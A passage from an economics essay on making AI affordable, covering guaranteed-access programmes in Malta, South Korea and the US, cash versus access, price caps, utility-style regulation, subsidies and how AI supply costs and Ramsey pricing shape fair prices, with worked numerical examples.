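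A slice of the world's computing capacity, unlike a subscription, grows as total capacity grows. Suppose the world's data centres can produce 1,000 trillion tokens a day, and a tenth of that is divided equally among a billion people. Each person gets 100,000 tokens a day. If capacity doubles, each gets 200,000 without a new negotiation. This would avoid the frozen discounts that buyers of HIV drugs faced.

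However, a guaranteed slice of computing power may be a poor substitute for income. At a price of $1 per million tokens, a person who sold an allotment of 100,000 tokens every day would make $36.50 a year. If the price then fell by 90 percent while capacity and the allotment doubled, the same person would make only $7.30. The falling prices that help people who want to use AI would hurt those who need to sell their share to pay the rent. Universal basic compute could replace a basic income only if computing power became worth a large part of everything the world produces.

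If people can sell their guaranteed tokens, the tokens go to whoever will pay most for them, and the guarantee becomes a small and unreliable cash payment. But if sales were banned, a farmer with no use for 100,000 tokens a day would get nothing from them, and a laboratory that needed them could not buy them. That would be especially wasteful while capacity is short. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training and running AI depend on finite and unevenly distributed energy, networks and computing power.

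### Sharing access across borders

A national guarantee does not help people in countries that cannot afford one. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways richer countries and AI companies could help.

Leading states could share what it takes to develop AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. This option gives the receiving country the most independence, but it is also the most dangerous if it spreads harmful capabilities or adds another competitor to an unsafe race. Leading states are also reluctant for strategic reasons, and they already restrict exports of advanced chips.

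A country can use AI without building it if others share finished AI through applications, APIs or open-source models. With an application or an API, however, it depends on a foreign supplier. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies they would otherwise refuse. For example, if a country's hospital system runs on a foreign API, the supplier's government can exert strong pressure by threatening to cut off access. Open-source models reduce that danger because a country can keep a copy, but nobody can take back a copy that turns out to be harmful.

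Companies or governments could instead share money from profits or tax revenue. Recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, but someone has to agree to hand it over, and the competing interests of companies and governments may make that impossible.

Dennis and colleagues also consider that guaranteed access may be unnecessary. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries when they wrote, and software spreads more easily than machines. Companies have since given away subscriptions in India for their own reasons. But a free chatbot is no use to someone without a device or a reliable connection, so the report's advice to start with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals seems sound. Dennis and colleagues regard both as low-risk, and an internet connection would be worth having even if AI proved less useful than expected.

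### The offers made so far

Several access commitments are now in place or about to begin. Here are their answers to the six questions:

| | Malta | South Korea | US public sector | People leaving the US military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Residents, and citizens abroad | All 52 million residents | About 23 million public employees | Anyone within 12 months of leaving |
| Model or plan | ChatGPT Plus | Chatbots and agents, at least half on domestic models | ChatGPT, including GPT-6 Astra | ChatGPT Plus |
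| Amount of use | The plan's normal limits | Unlimited | As much as the agency pays for | The plan's normal limits |
| Duration | One year | To 2030 | October 2026 to December 2028 | One year |
| Conditions | An AI course | None based on income | No minimum order | Proof of service, one use only |
| Who pays | Free to users; OpenAI's announcement gives no cost to the state | The state, for chips in 2026 and running costs from 2027 | The agency, at half the usual price for usage | OpenAI |

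#### Malta

OpenAI (2026) announced the Maltese programme in May. The University of Malta developed the course, which teaches what AI can and cannot do. A government agency distributes the subscriptions to people who finish it.

The course gives people a better chance of using the subscription well and discourages those with little interest in AI from taking one that someone must pay for. It will also discourage some people who would benefit, such as a parent with two jobs and no free evenings.

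Malta has a little over half a million people. Giving half a million of them ChatGPT Plus for a year would cost 120 million dollars at the list price of 20 dollars a month. The actual cost depends on how many people finish the course and what discount the government obtained, and OpenAI's announcement includes neither figure. Each subscription ends after a year, when many users may have come to rely on it.

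#### South Korea

South Korea's *AI for All* comes much closer to a public service. Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the government chose three groups of companies from six applicants. The telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT each lead one group, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, leads the third. Han (2026) writes in *Can AI be a public utility?* that officials regard AI as a basic competency, like arithmetic or the Korean alphabet.

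People in South Korea will be able to ask for bookings and payments by messaging app, phone call or text message (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). This should help older people who would never install a chatbot. An agent for public services will also find benefits and file applications (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). For a poor household, a benefit it had never claimed could be worth much more than the chatbot.

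The promise of unlimited use is the hardest to believe. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reported doubts in July about the cost of tokens and the efficiency of the models. The government is supplying up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, or one for about every 100,000 people. If each chip produced 5,000 tokens a second around the clock, each resident would get about 4,300 tokens a day, enough for a few short conversations. If only a tenth of residents used the service on a given day, each would get 43,000, but an agent that reads several web pages to make one booking could use all of them. The companies may add their own chips, and the state plans to pay running costs from 2027. Without much more capacity, though, "unlimited" is likely to mean slow answers at busy times or a weaker model.

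TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'* supports wide access but urges governments to abandon unlimited use. A generous cap would be better because it would not affect most people and would stop a few heavy users from taking capacity that everyone else has paid for through taxes.

The rule on domestic models has a different purpose, to build up the Korean AI industry, and it may conflict with the guarantee. If the Korean models are worse than the free version of ChatGPT, people will keep using ChatGPT, and the state will have paid for a service few want. The public trial moved from September to October. Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* reports that the companies were completing final reviews before the launch, so the first evidence on nationwide use will come in 2027.

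#### American public employees

The US offer covers people at work, whatever they earn. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), federal, state, local and tribal governments no longer pay the usual licence fee of 15 dollars per user per month, and they pay half price for what they use. Without the fee, an agency can give every employee an account and pay nothing for those who never open it.

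The government's bill for AI may still rise. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT for a year for 1 dollar (GSA, 2025). Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use 20 dollars' worth of AI a month at normal prices. If the agency later renews at half the normal price, it will pay 1.2 million dollars a year. That may be good value, but a lasting price can be much higher than a launch offer.

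GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and wider access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If the savings are measured against list prices, they overstate the benefit, because agencies would not have bought as much at full price. The access figure also doesn't show how much employees use the tools. In one encouraging example from OpenAI, 92 percent of participating experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported productivity gains from using ChatGPT for literature reviews. However, OpenAI chose the example, and the experts were assessing their own work.

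California's agreement of December 2026 applies the same terms to its state and local agencies. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026) gives the example of Minnesota, where translations that once took weeks now take linguists under 48 hours to draft with ChatGPT. Such a deal could similarly help residents who don't use ChatGPT themselves, including people with little English. California had already obtained Claude at half price in July, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). Ordinary competition for a large account is enough to explain why two rivals offered the state the same discount.

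#### Veterans and researchers

OpenAI's *Free ChatGPT for transitioning U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2025) describes how a free year of ChatGPT Plus can help with writing a CV, practising for interviews and understanding benefits. The timing is sensible, because people need this help most in the year they change careers. About 200,000 people leave the US military each year, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus to help veterans* (2025), so the subscriptions would have a total list price of at most 48 million dollars a year. Most veterans left too long ago to qualify. The offer is also partly a free trial, because the plan renews at the standard rate unless the user cancels, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for service members, veterans, retirees terms of service*.

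OpenAI has also offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). This is a small version of Schnidman and Korinek's proposal to put research first. Neither this offer nor the one for veterans is based on financial need.

### What cheap broadband did for poor families

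It will take years to learn whether these programmes change people's lives, but the effects of an earlier access commitment by a private company have been measured. In 2011, the American cable company Comcast launched Internet Essentials, which offered broadband for 9.95 dollars a month to families whose children qualified for free school lunches. Comcast had promised regulators such a service to win approval for its merger with NBCUniversal.

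The economist George Zuo measured the programme's effect on employment in *Wired and Hired* (2021). He compared eligible people with ineligible people, rather than subscribers with non-subscribers, because people who sign up for broadband may already be keener to find work. He made this comparison before and after the programme began, in places with more and less Comcast coverage. This design removes changes shared by eligible people everywhere or by everyone in Comcast's territory, leaving the improvement specific to eligible people in places where they could get the offer.

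Zuo found that the offer raised employment among eligible people. Not all of them subscribed, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. If a third had subscribed, for example, the effect per subscriber would be three times the average across everyone eligible. The estimate would be wrong if something else had helped poor families in Comcast's territory at the same time.

The result supports guaranteed access to a tool people need to find work, even if users pay a small charge. It applies only partly to AI. Broadband let people see vacancies they would otherwise have missed, which also helps employers fill jobs. An AI that polishes job applications may only move one applicant ahead of another, and the advantage disappears once everyone has it. AI that teaches a skill or finds an unclaimed benefit is more like broadband, because one person can gain without another losing.

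### Access or the same amount in cash

Economists usually start with a preference for cash, because a person who receives 240 dollars can buy a year of ChatGPT Plus or choose something more useful. The argument is strongest for the very poor. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. At the poverty line then in use, 2.15 dollars a day, 240 dollars is almost four months' income, and few families that poor would spend it on a chatbot.

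The argument for cash assumes that people can buy the service at a fair price. In the one-market example, 100 people value the service at anything from almost 100 dollars down to nothing, and the monopolist charges 60 dollars. If the state gives all of them the service, they end up with 5,000 dollars of value in total. If it gives them the money instead, they end up with the money plus the 800 dollars in consumer surplus that buyers already had.

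| What the state pays per person | Total cost | Users' gain from free access | Users' gain with cash instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| 42 | 4,200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6,800 |

Free access is better than cash as long as the state pays less than 42 dollars per person. Cash alone leaves the price at 60 dollars, so most people still go without the service, although it costs only 20 dollars to supply. If competition had already lowered the market price to 20 dollars, cash would be better even if the state could buy at that price. Users would gain 5,200 dollars, because nobody would receive a service worth less to them than it costs.

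These calculations count every dollar equally and are based on the assumption that people know what AI is worth to them. Many people don't know this until they have tried it, which is a reason to offer a free year and a course, but a weaker reason to keep paying once they can judge for themselves. A guarantee also adds little where advertising already funds a free basic chatbot. There, the state would do better to pay for connections, training or the stronger models that people need for work.

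A government also needs bargaining power to get a price well below 60 dollars a head. A country of half a million people may have little, unless the developer wants to use it as a showcase. A large country that can get the service for 30 dollars a head could ask why its residents should pay 60 when they buy it individually.

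## The case for public limits on AI prices

A government that can buy AI for 30 dollars a head could also cap the price developers charge anyone at 30 dollars. People who favour such limits doubt that developers will keep prices down by choice. In the one-market example, cutting the price from 60 dollars to 20 costs the monopolist 1,600 dollars in profit, and shareholders can replace managers who give up that much. Even the socially minded firm in Lehr and Restrepo's model charges more than their planner would. If developers will not give up profit voluntarily, low prices have to come from competition or, where competition fails, from the state.

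### Why competition might fade

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks, increasingly tend towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. A second developer would have to pay the large fixed cost of training again. The same model can also edit text, plan holidays and check code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

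The force grows because training keeps getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models roughly tripled each year. Suppose each developer must spend 1 billion dollars a year on training to keep up, and customers pay developers a combined 10 billion more than it costs to run the models. The market can then support ten developers. If training costs triple every year while the 10 billion only doubles, it can support two developers after three years and only one after four. If both triple, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear which will grow faster.

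Competition was nevertheless fierce at the time. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had overtaken the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers would prefer the top-ranked model to the second only about 55 percent of the time. When products are this similar, a seller that charges more soon loses customers. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. Newcomers with enough money could catch up quickly, as xAI did within 17 months of its founding. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, gave its models away.

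AI prices have moved in both directions in 2026. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the price of one model by 75 percent in May, after prices had risen across the industry. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) expected further cuts as models became more alike and cheaper to run. According to Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026), by late August OpenAI was preparing to cut the prices of two models by 80 and 20 percent, and Anthropic had dropped a planned increase. But Chen's *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers had begun raising prices to earn a better return on their investment.

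Korinek and Vipra warn that a price war can end in monopoly. Many digital platforms lost money for years while they fought for customers, until most dropped out and the survivors raised their profits. AI lacks the strong network effects that helped those survivors, but a leading lab can use its better model to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading labs to share research and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, as far as safety allows.

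Even a short lead in AI can be costly for customers. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader charges monopoly prices for the few months until a rival overtakes it.

### A country that imports its AI

Most countries will buy AI from foreign companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a small country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier.

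The country has two sectors. In one, many firms make different versions of a product, and AI can do the work of their unskilled staff. The other, which might be care or teaching, does not use AI and hires the workers who lose their jobs. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so wages fall.

The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a firm produces and an access fee for using AI at all, and the money from both leaves the country. A usage fee raises the cost of every unit, and firms pass it on to buyers. An access fee raises the cost of being in business, so fewer firms survive and buyers have less choice.

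To see how the fees work together, suppose households spend 1,200 dollars on the product and each firm faces a demand elasticity of 2, so it charges twice its unit cost. Each firm also pays a 6-dollar licence fee to its own government, which returns the money to households. A unit cost 10 dollars to make before AI, and with AI it costs 2 dollars in skilled labour plus the usage fee.

A firm will pay for AI only if it could not do better with the old method. But when its rivals adopt AI, they dismiss workers, wages fall and the old method gets cheaper. Say it now costs 8 dollars. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest pairs of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier:

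highest usage fee = old unit cost × [licence / (licence + access fee)]^(1/(elasticity − 1)) − skilled labour.

In this case, the highest usage fee is 8 × 6/(6 + access fee) − 2. That is 6 dollars with no access fee and 2 dollars with an access fee of 6 dollars. The supplier earns the most by charging the 6-dollar access fee and the 2-dollar usage fee. The table shows the effects of regulation, holding wages and total spending fixed.

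| | Usage fee | Access fee | Product price | Firms | Price adjusted for choice | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2 | 6 | 8 | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| Access fee capped at 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 75 | 100 | 550 |
| Access fee banned | 6 | 0 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 450 |
| Access fee banned, usage fee capped at 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100 | 50 | 300 |

The adjusted price accounts for the value buyers place on choice. At this elasticity, halving the number of firms hurts buyers as much as doubling the price.

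Capping the access fee at 2 dollars would cost the supplier 150 dollars if it left its usage fee alone. It recovers 100 dollars of that by raising the usage fee to 4. Buyers have more firms to choose from but pay more to each, and end up no better off. They gain only when the regulator limits both fees. The same happens at other elasticities, because the supplier always leaves firms just willing to use AI. Buyers' gains therefore depend on what a firm could have offered them without AI.

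In the unregulated case, the adjusted price falls from 125 before AI to 100 only because displaced workers accept lower wages, which reduces the cost of the old method from 10 dollars to 8. The supplier keeps the whole saving from the technology itself. Household incomes would also fall because 600 of the 1,200 dollars goes abroad, but the table does not include this loss.

### The double harm to displaced workers

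In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a high AI price at least protects the pay of the people AI competes with. Athey and Scott Morton show how a high price can instead hurt workers whose pay AI has already cut, by making the goods they buy more expensive. Suppose a clerk's pay falls from 100 dollars to 80 when firms adopt AI. If AI is cheap, the goods she used to buy for 100 dollars now cost 90, so her pay buys 89 percent of what it did before. If the supplier then raises its fees and the same goods cost 95 dollars, her pay buys only 84 percent.

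The higher fee does not bring back her job because firms in this model either automate completely or not at all, and none rehires anyone while AI remains cheaper. Lehr and Restrepo assume instead that people go on selling the same work alongside AI. Each assumption fits some workplaces. A call centre that has closed its offices will not reopen them just because its AI bill rises by a tenth, but a law firm that still divides work between junior lawyers and AI might shift some of it back to the lawyers.

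The double harm also depends on the sector that takes in displaced workers. If skilled and unskilled workers there depend on each other's work, unskilled workers may even gain when higher AI fees push skilled workers into the sector. Athey and Scott Morton call their models deliberately stylised and do not estimate the harm for any real country. They conclude that broad gains require not only AI prices that fall with costs, which a price limit provides, but also useful work for the people AI displaces, which it does not.

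### Poor countries that sell labour and buy AI

AI can hurt a poor country as an exporter before the country pays for any AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models a country that exports goods made with cheap labour and imports its consumption goods. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, which automation raises.

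Suppose there are 2 units of capital for each worker and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises by 7 percent, but labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, so the wage falls by 11 percent. A country with only labour to sell loses 11 percent of its export income while the world as a whole gets richer. With enough capital per worker, the growth in output would outweigh the smaller share and wages would rise.

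A rich country can tax the winners and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nobody can do this across borders. They expect a few very large firms in powerful countries to supply AI to the whole world. The governments best placed to restrain those firms have little reason to do so on behalf of foreign customers. Korinek and Stiglitz want competition policy that reaches across borders, patent rules suited to poor countries, and a tax system that lets countries tax digital sales in their territory. Such a tax would raise money for a poor country, but the supplier might recover part of it by raising prices there.

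A small country could cap AI prices on its own, but the supplier might leave. Few countries have the leverage that Brazil, a large customer, had over the makers of HIV drugs. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that countries could get leverage from controlling access to local data or financial systems, and from open models that give buyers an alternative. They also warn that a country loses leverage if it lets its own firms and skills disappear after switching to imported AI.

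### Price caps and allowed profits

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, finds that the businesses governments have regulated as utilities usually supply a service that other activities depend on, in markets where competition works badly. Examples include railways, banks, electricity companies and, at one time, grain elevators. AI could come to fit this description. Sitaraman also stresses that regulators never applied a single set of rules to all of these industries.

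American regulators let an electricity company charge enough to cover its costs plus a profit they consider fair, as the Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* explains. The company typically gets a monopoly over its territory in exchange for serving everyone there, as described in the American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026).

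Such a rule would help users in the one-market example. If training costs 1,000 dollars and the regulator allows a 10 percent return on it, the price falls from 60 dollars to about 38. But the developer's profit then rises with its spending. If it spends 1,400 dollars on training without improving the model, its allowed profit rises from 100 dollars to 140 and the price rises to about 52. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge which training runs were worthwhile, something the developer understands far better.

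A price cap avoids the problem by fixing a maximum price and letting the developer keep whatever it saves. That rewards the developer for cutting costs, but also for cutting quality, which is easy in AI because a developer can send some questions to a smaller model without telling anyone. A cap on the price per token has another loophole, since the developer earns twice as much if its model takes 2,000 tokens to answer a question instead of 1,000. Costs also change so fast that a cap could be far too high within a year. As in the imported-AI example, a cap that covers only one kind of fee may do nothing for buyers.

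Regulators can also end up serving the companies they oversee. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New State-Level Model Leg. Reins in Excess Utility Profits to Lower Costs* (2026) similarly accuses electricity regulators of giving utilities excessive profits. The airline case is more worrying for AI, because a regulator that kept out new developers would remove the main force that has lowered prices so far.

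### Equal treatment

A non-discrimination duty stops a supplier from favouring some customers over others. Ramzanali and Rajan propose one for companies that sell access to foundation models. It would bar these companies from unreasonably varying price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own products. Their example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's Claude. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the startup's access. Anthropic said it did not want to help a competitor, but it also sold its own coding tool.

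The railways offer a precedent, since they used to charge some customers much more than others. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, published rates and standard accounts ended secret deals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) would go further and separate some parts of the AI industry from others, which would remove the motive for favouritism.

Equal treatment protects businesses that build on AI, but it does not make AI cheap. A monopolist could charge everyone 60 dollars and still comply. A badly written rule could even hurt the poor by banning the discounts they receive. American utility law leaves some room for discounts, since Korinek and Vipra describe it as requiring the same price for similar customers who receive similar services. The law would need to explicitly allow lower prices for customers in different circumstances, such as a clinic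 in Kenya compared with a bank in New York, or developers might drop their discounts for fear of being sued.

### A public supplier

A government could sell its own AI instead of setting a price. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier proposes publicly funded foundation models that would exist alongside private ones and give people a baseline for price and quality.

How far a public model lowers private prices depends on its quality. Suppose the government sells its model at the running cost of 20 dollars, and every user values it at 15 dollars less than the developer's. The developer can then charge at most 35 dollars without losing its customers. If the gap in quality grows to 40 dollars, the developer can go back to charging 60 dollars. Taxpayers would have to keep paying for new training runs to prevent that.

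Governments have mostly chosen cheaper arrangements. Sitaraman, in *Public Options*, counts nine that are pursuing some form of public AI, including India, Japan, Canada and the European Union. Some of these efforts, such as South Korea's free access programme, rely on private companies to provide the service. That can widen access without creating an independent competitor. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both central management and public ownership of AI. That objection is stronger against a state monopoly than against a single public model that people can choose not to use.

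### When intervention backfires

Governments can also try to make AI cheaper by subsidising it, but the developer may keep the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies three firms: an established developer, a company that builds an application on its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. The established developer chooses a licence fee and how open to make its model. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, but it also helps the rival learn from the model.

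Suppose the application company earns 10 dollars per unit of use and pays a licence fee of 2, leaving 8. If the government adds a subsidy of 2 dollars and the developer responds by raising its fee to 5, the company keeps only 7 and has less reason to improve its product than before the subsidy. Xu and colleagues find that a developer can absorb a subsidy completely, by charging more or by making its model less open, and leave everyone further down the chain worse off.

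They find a similar danger in forcing developers to be open. A developer with a strong hold on its customers may keep fees low today to bind them more closely. If the law forces it to open its model fully, it may abandon this strategy and charge a high fee while it can. The application company then invests less, and users get a worse product. In the model, the developer can choose only between a high fee and a low one, so it reacts more abruptly than it would if it could adjust the fee gradually.

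In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study two companies that sell competing applications built on the same foundation model. Both pay its developer to fine-tune the model on their own data. If a policy makes them compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and may spend less on improving it. For example, a company that makes 30 dollars from each of 100 customers can afford 2,000 dollars of fine-tuning to keep them. If competition cuts that to 15 dollars per customer, the company makes only 1,500 dollars, which is less than the fine-tuning costs.

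Qian and colleagues find that policies to promote price competition among applications help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low. Policies that promote competition on quality, such as stopping companies from exaggerating what their AI can do, always help. As computing gets cheaper, a government might therefore need to switch from promoting price competition to subsidizing computing.

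Xu and colleagues give that government a reason to hesitate, since the developer might absorb the subsidy. Making the subsidy conditional on a frozen licence fee would be a sensible precaution, though the developer could still respond by making its model less open. Neither economic model includes a cap on the developer's own price, so neither is evidence against such a cap.

### What governments have done

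As of December 2026, no government appears to have capped the price of AI. The closest measures deal with other prices, or with prices that are too low.

In September 2026, China's planning agency and market regulator published a common method for deciding whether manufacturers are illegally selling below cost (Yu, 2026, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*). Officials also promised cost investigations and price inspections of companies that engage in "malicious" price cutting (Global Times, 2026, *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*). These measures are not specific to AI, but if regulators applied the same approach to Chinese AI developers, some of the world's cheapest models could become more expensive.

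Chinese cities have preferred subsidies for AI. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing committed 100 million yuan a year to help companies pay for computing power, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes.

The debate over prices in Washington is about electricity. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would protect consumers from sharp rises in power prices. It also reports that President Trump has pressed technology companies to pay for the power their AI uses. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain that the United States governs AI through laws written for other industries and never regulated the markets AI depends on. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Without one, no part of the federal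 government would have the staff or data to set an AI price.

### Whether limits would stop investment

The main objection to price limits is that developers invest because they hope for large profits. Athey and Scott Morton accept that restricting those profits too aggressively might reduce innovation. In Korinek and Vipra's account of the platform wars, the hope of a future monopoly also attracted many competitors and drove prices down, which strengthens the objection.

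The objection is strong against a cap that covers only the costs of projects that succeed. Suppose training costs 1,000 dollars and has a 70 percent chance of producing a model people want. At the monopoly price, success earns 1,600 dollars, or 1,120 on average, so the developer goes ahead. With a cap at the break-even price of 35.50, success earns 1,000 dollars, or 700 on average, so the developer does not build the model and users get nothing. But a cap of about 47 dollars would cover the risk of failure and still give users 1,400 dollars of consumer surplus, compared with 800 at the monopoly price. The objection is therefore a reason to set a cap carefully, and it rules out caps only if regulators will inevitably set them too low.

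Past price cuts do not show whether developers need high prices to keep investing in training. Spending on training kept growing while prices collapsed, but developers may have accepted low prices only because they expected higher ones later. A permanent cap would remove that expectation.

A better test would be a binding cap in a large market, such as the United States or the European Union, because a developer that sells worldwide would lose little revenue from a cap in a small country. If the objection is right, developers that depend on the capped market should cut their planned training budgets by more than developers that sell mainly elsewhere, and new models should arrive later or be less capable. If the dependent developers' share prices fell but their training budgets did not, the cap would have taken profit they did not need for investment.

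## What AI costs to supply

A regulator that caps AI prices, or a developer that promises to sell at cost, first has to know the cost. Outsiders have little information about it. Developers know what they spent last quarter, but next year's cost per answer will depend on how many customers they have and how much computing each answer takes.

### Fixed and variable costs

Korinek and Vipra count a fixed cost for training a model, a smaller fixed cost for fine-tuning it to each field of use, and a running cost for inference. Inference was cheap when they wrote in 2024. OpenAI charged 1 dollar for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, a price thought to be close to the cost of producing them.

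A trained model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. By Korinek and Vipra's reasoning, the best price for the file is zero, which is what Meta charged for its Llama models. But anyone who downloads Llama still has to pay for the chips and power to run it.

Published estimates of training costs usually count only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of 130 million dollars for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Research, like training, is a fixed cost, since it doesn't rise when a model answers one more question. A developer that stopped research could charge much less for its current model until a rival overtook it.

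| Cost | What one more answer adds | When the developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Nothing | Before each new model |
| Research and trial runs | Nothing | At each new budget |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | For each new field of use |
| Chips and data centres | Nothing while some are idle, a lot when all are busy | When contracts end |
| Power | A little | As use rises and falls |

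Chips are the hardest cost to classify as fixed or variable. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven computing contracts worth 630 billion dollars in the prospectus Anthropic published before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic cannot cancel contracts making up 70 percent of that value. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of the cost of inference is therefore fixed for years, however much customers use the models.

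### Paying for a training run

In the one-market example, the lowest single price that recovers 1,000 dollars of training is about 35.50. It solves

(P − 20) × (100 − P) = 1,000,

and economists call it average-cost pricing, because each buyer pays the running cost plus an equal share of the training bill.

The share is hard to set because it depends on sales, which depend on the price. A developer that expected to sell 80 units would add $12.50 to the running cost and charge $32.50. It would then sell only 67.5 units and lose about $156.

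A mistake about demand does more damage. If every buyer values the service at 10 dollars less than expected, the break-even price rises to 40. If the drop is 20 dollars, no single price recovers the training cost, because even the most profitable one brings in only 900. A firm that promises to charge average cost therefore raises its price when demand is disappointing, while an ordinary monopolist would cut it.

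The developer must also guess how long the model will sell. If demand stayed the same for two years, it could recover 500 dollars a year at a price of about 26.80 dollars, and users would gain about 5,350 dollars over the two years. If it recovered everything in the first year and then charged 20 dollars, users would gain about 5,280 dollars, but they would wait a year for the low price. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months will want to recover its money early.

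A fee plus a unit price can avoid the deadweight loss altogether. Suppose ten identical firms make up the whole market. At 20 dollars a unit, each buys 8 units and gains 320 dollars. If each also pays a fee of 100 dollars, it still buys 8 units, because an extra unit still costs 20 dollars. The fees cover the training bill, and the firms keep 2,200 dollars between them, 120 more than at the single price of 35.50.

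But a village clinic that would gain only 60 dollars from the service will not pay a fee of 100 dollars. It might have bought a little at 35.50 dollars a unit with no fee. The fee has to be lower for small or poor customers, and others then have to pay more.

### Why Ramsey pricing can burden the poor

A developer with several kinds of customer can recover its fixed costs unevenly. In 1927, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a given sum from taxes on goods while doing the least damage. Applied to prices, his answer resembles Lerner's rule:

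(P − MC) / P = k / elasticity,

where k is the same for every group of customers. A k of one gives monopoly prices and a k of zero gives marginal cost. The developer chooses the lowest k that pays its fixed costs. Customers with less elastic demand pay a higher markup, because they go on buying and little trade is lost.

For example, two groups might use a medical AI that costs 20 dollars a unit to run. Patients in a district without a doctor have an elasticity of 1.5. Companies whose own medical staff could do the work have an elasticity of 3. With k at 0.5, the patients pay 30 dollars and the companies pay 24. Each unit a patient buys contributes 10 dollars to the cost of training, and each unit a company buys contributes 4.

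This is efficient if a dollar is valued equally whoever holds it, but the patients keep buying only because they have no alternative. The poor will often have no alternative either if AI does the work of a doctor, lawyer or tutor whom richer people can already afford. Where poor customers would give up the service if its price rose, their demand is more elastic and Ramsey pricing gives them lower prices.

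A developer can correct the rule by replacing k with 1 − (1 − k) × w, where w is the group's welfare weight. If a patient's dollar counts one and a half times as much as a company's, the patients' price falls from 30 dollars to 24, the same as the companies pay. Both prices must then rise slightly to replace the lost revenue. To use this version, the developer has to know not only who is poor but also how customers respond to prices, which is already hard to measure.

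### When the chips are full

Suppose the developer can no longer serve everyone who pays, because it has chips for only 50 units. Chips and power still cost 20 dollars a unit, but the real cost of serving one more customer is now the forgone use by someone else who would have paid 50 dollars.

At a price of 20, 80 people want the service and 30 must go without. The result depends on who gets the 50 units:

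| How the developer allocates 50 units | Users' gain | Developer's earnings | Gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By price, at 50 dollars | 1,250 | 1,500 | 0 |
| By lottery, at 20 dollars | 2,000 | 0 | 750 |
| By queue, at 20 dollars | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 |

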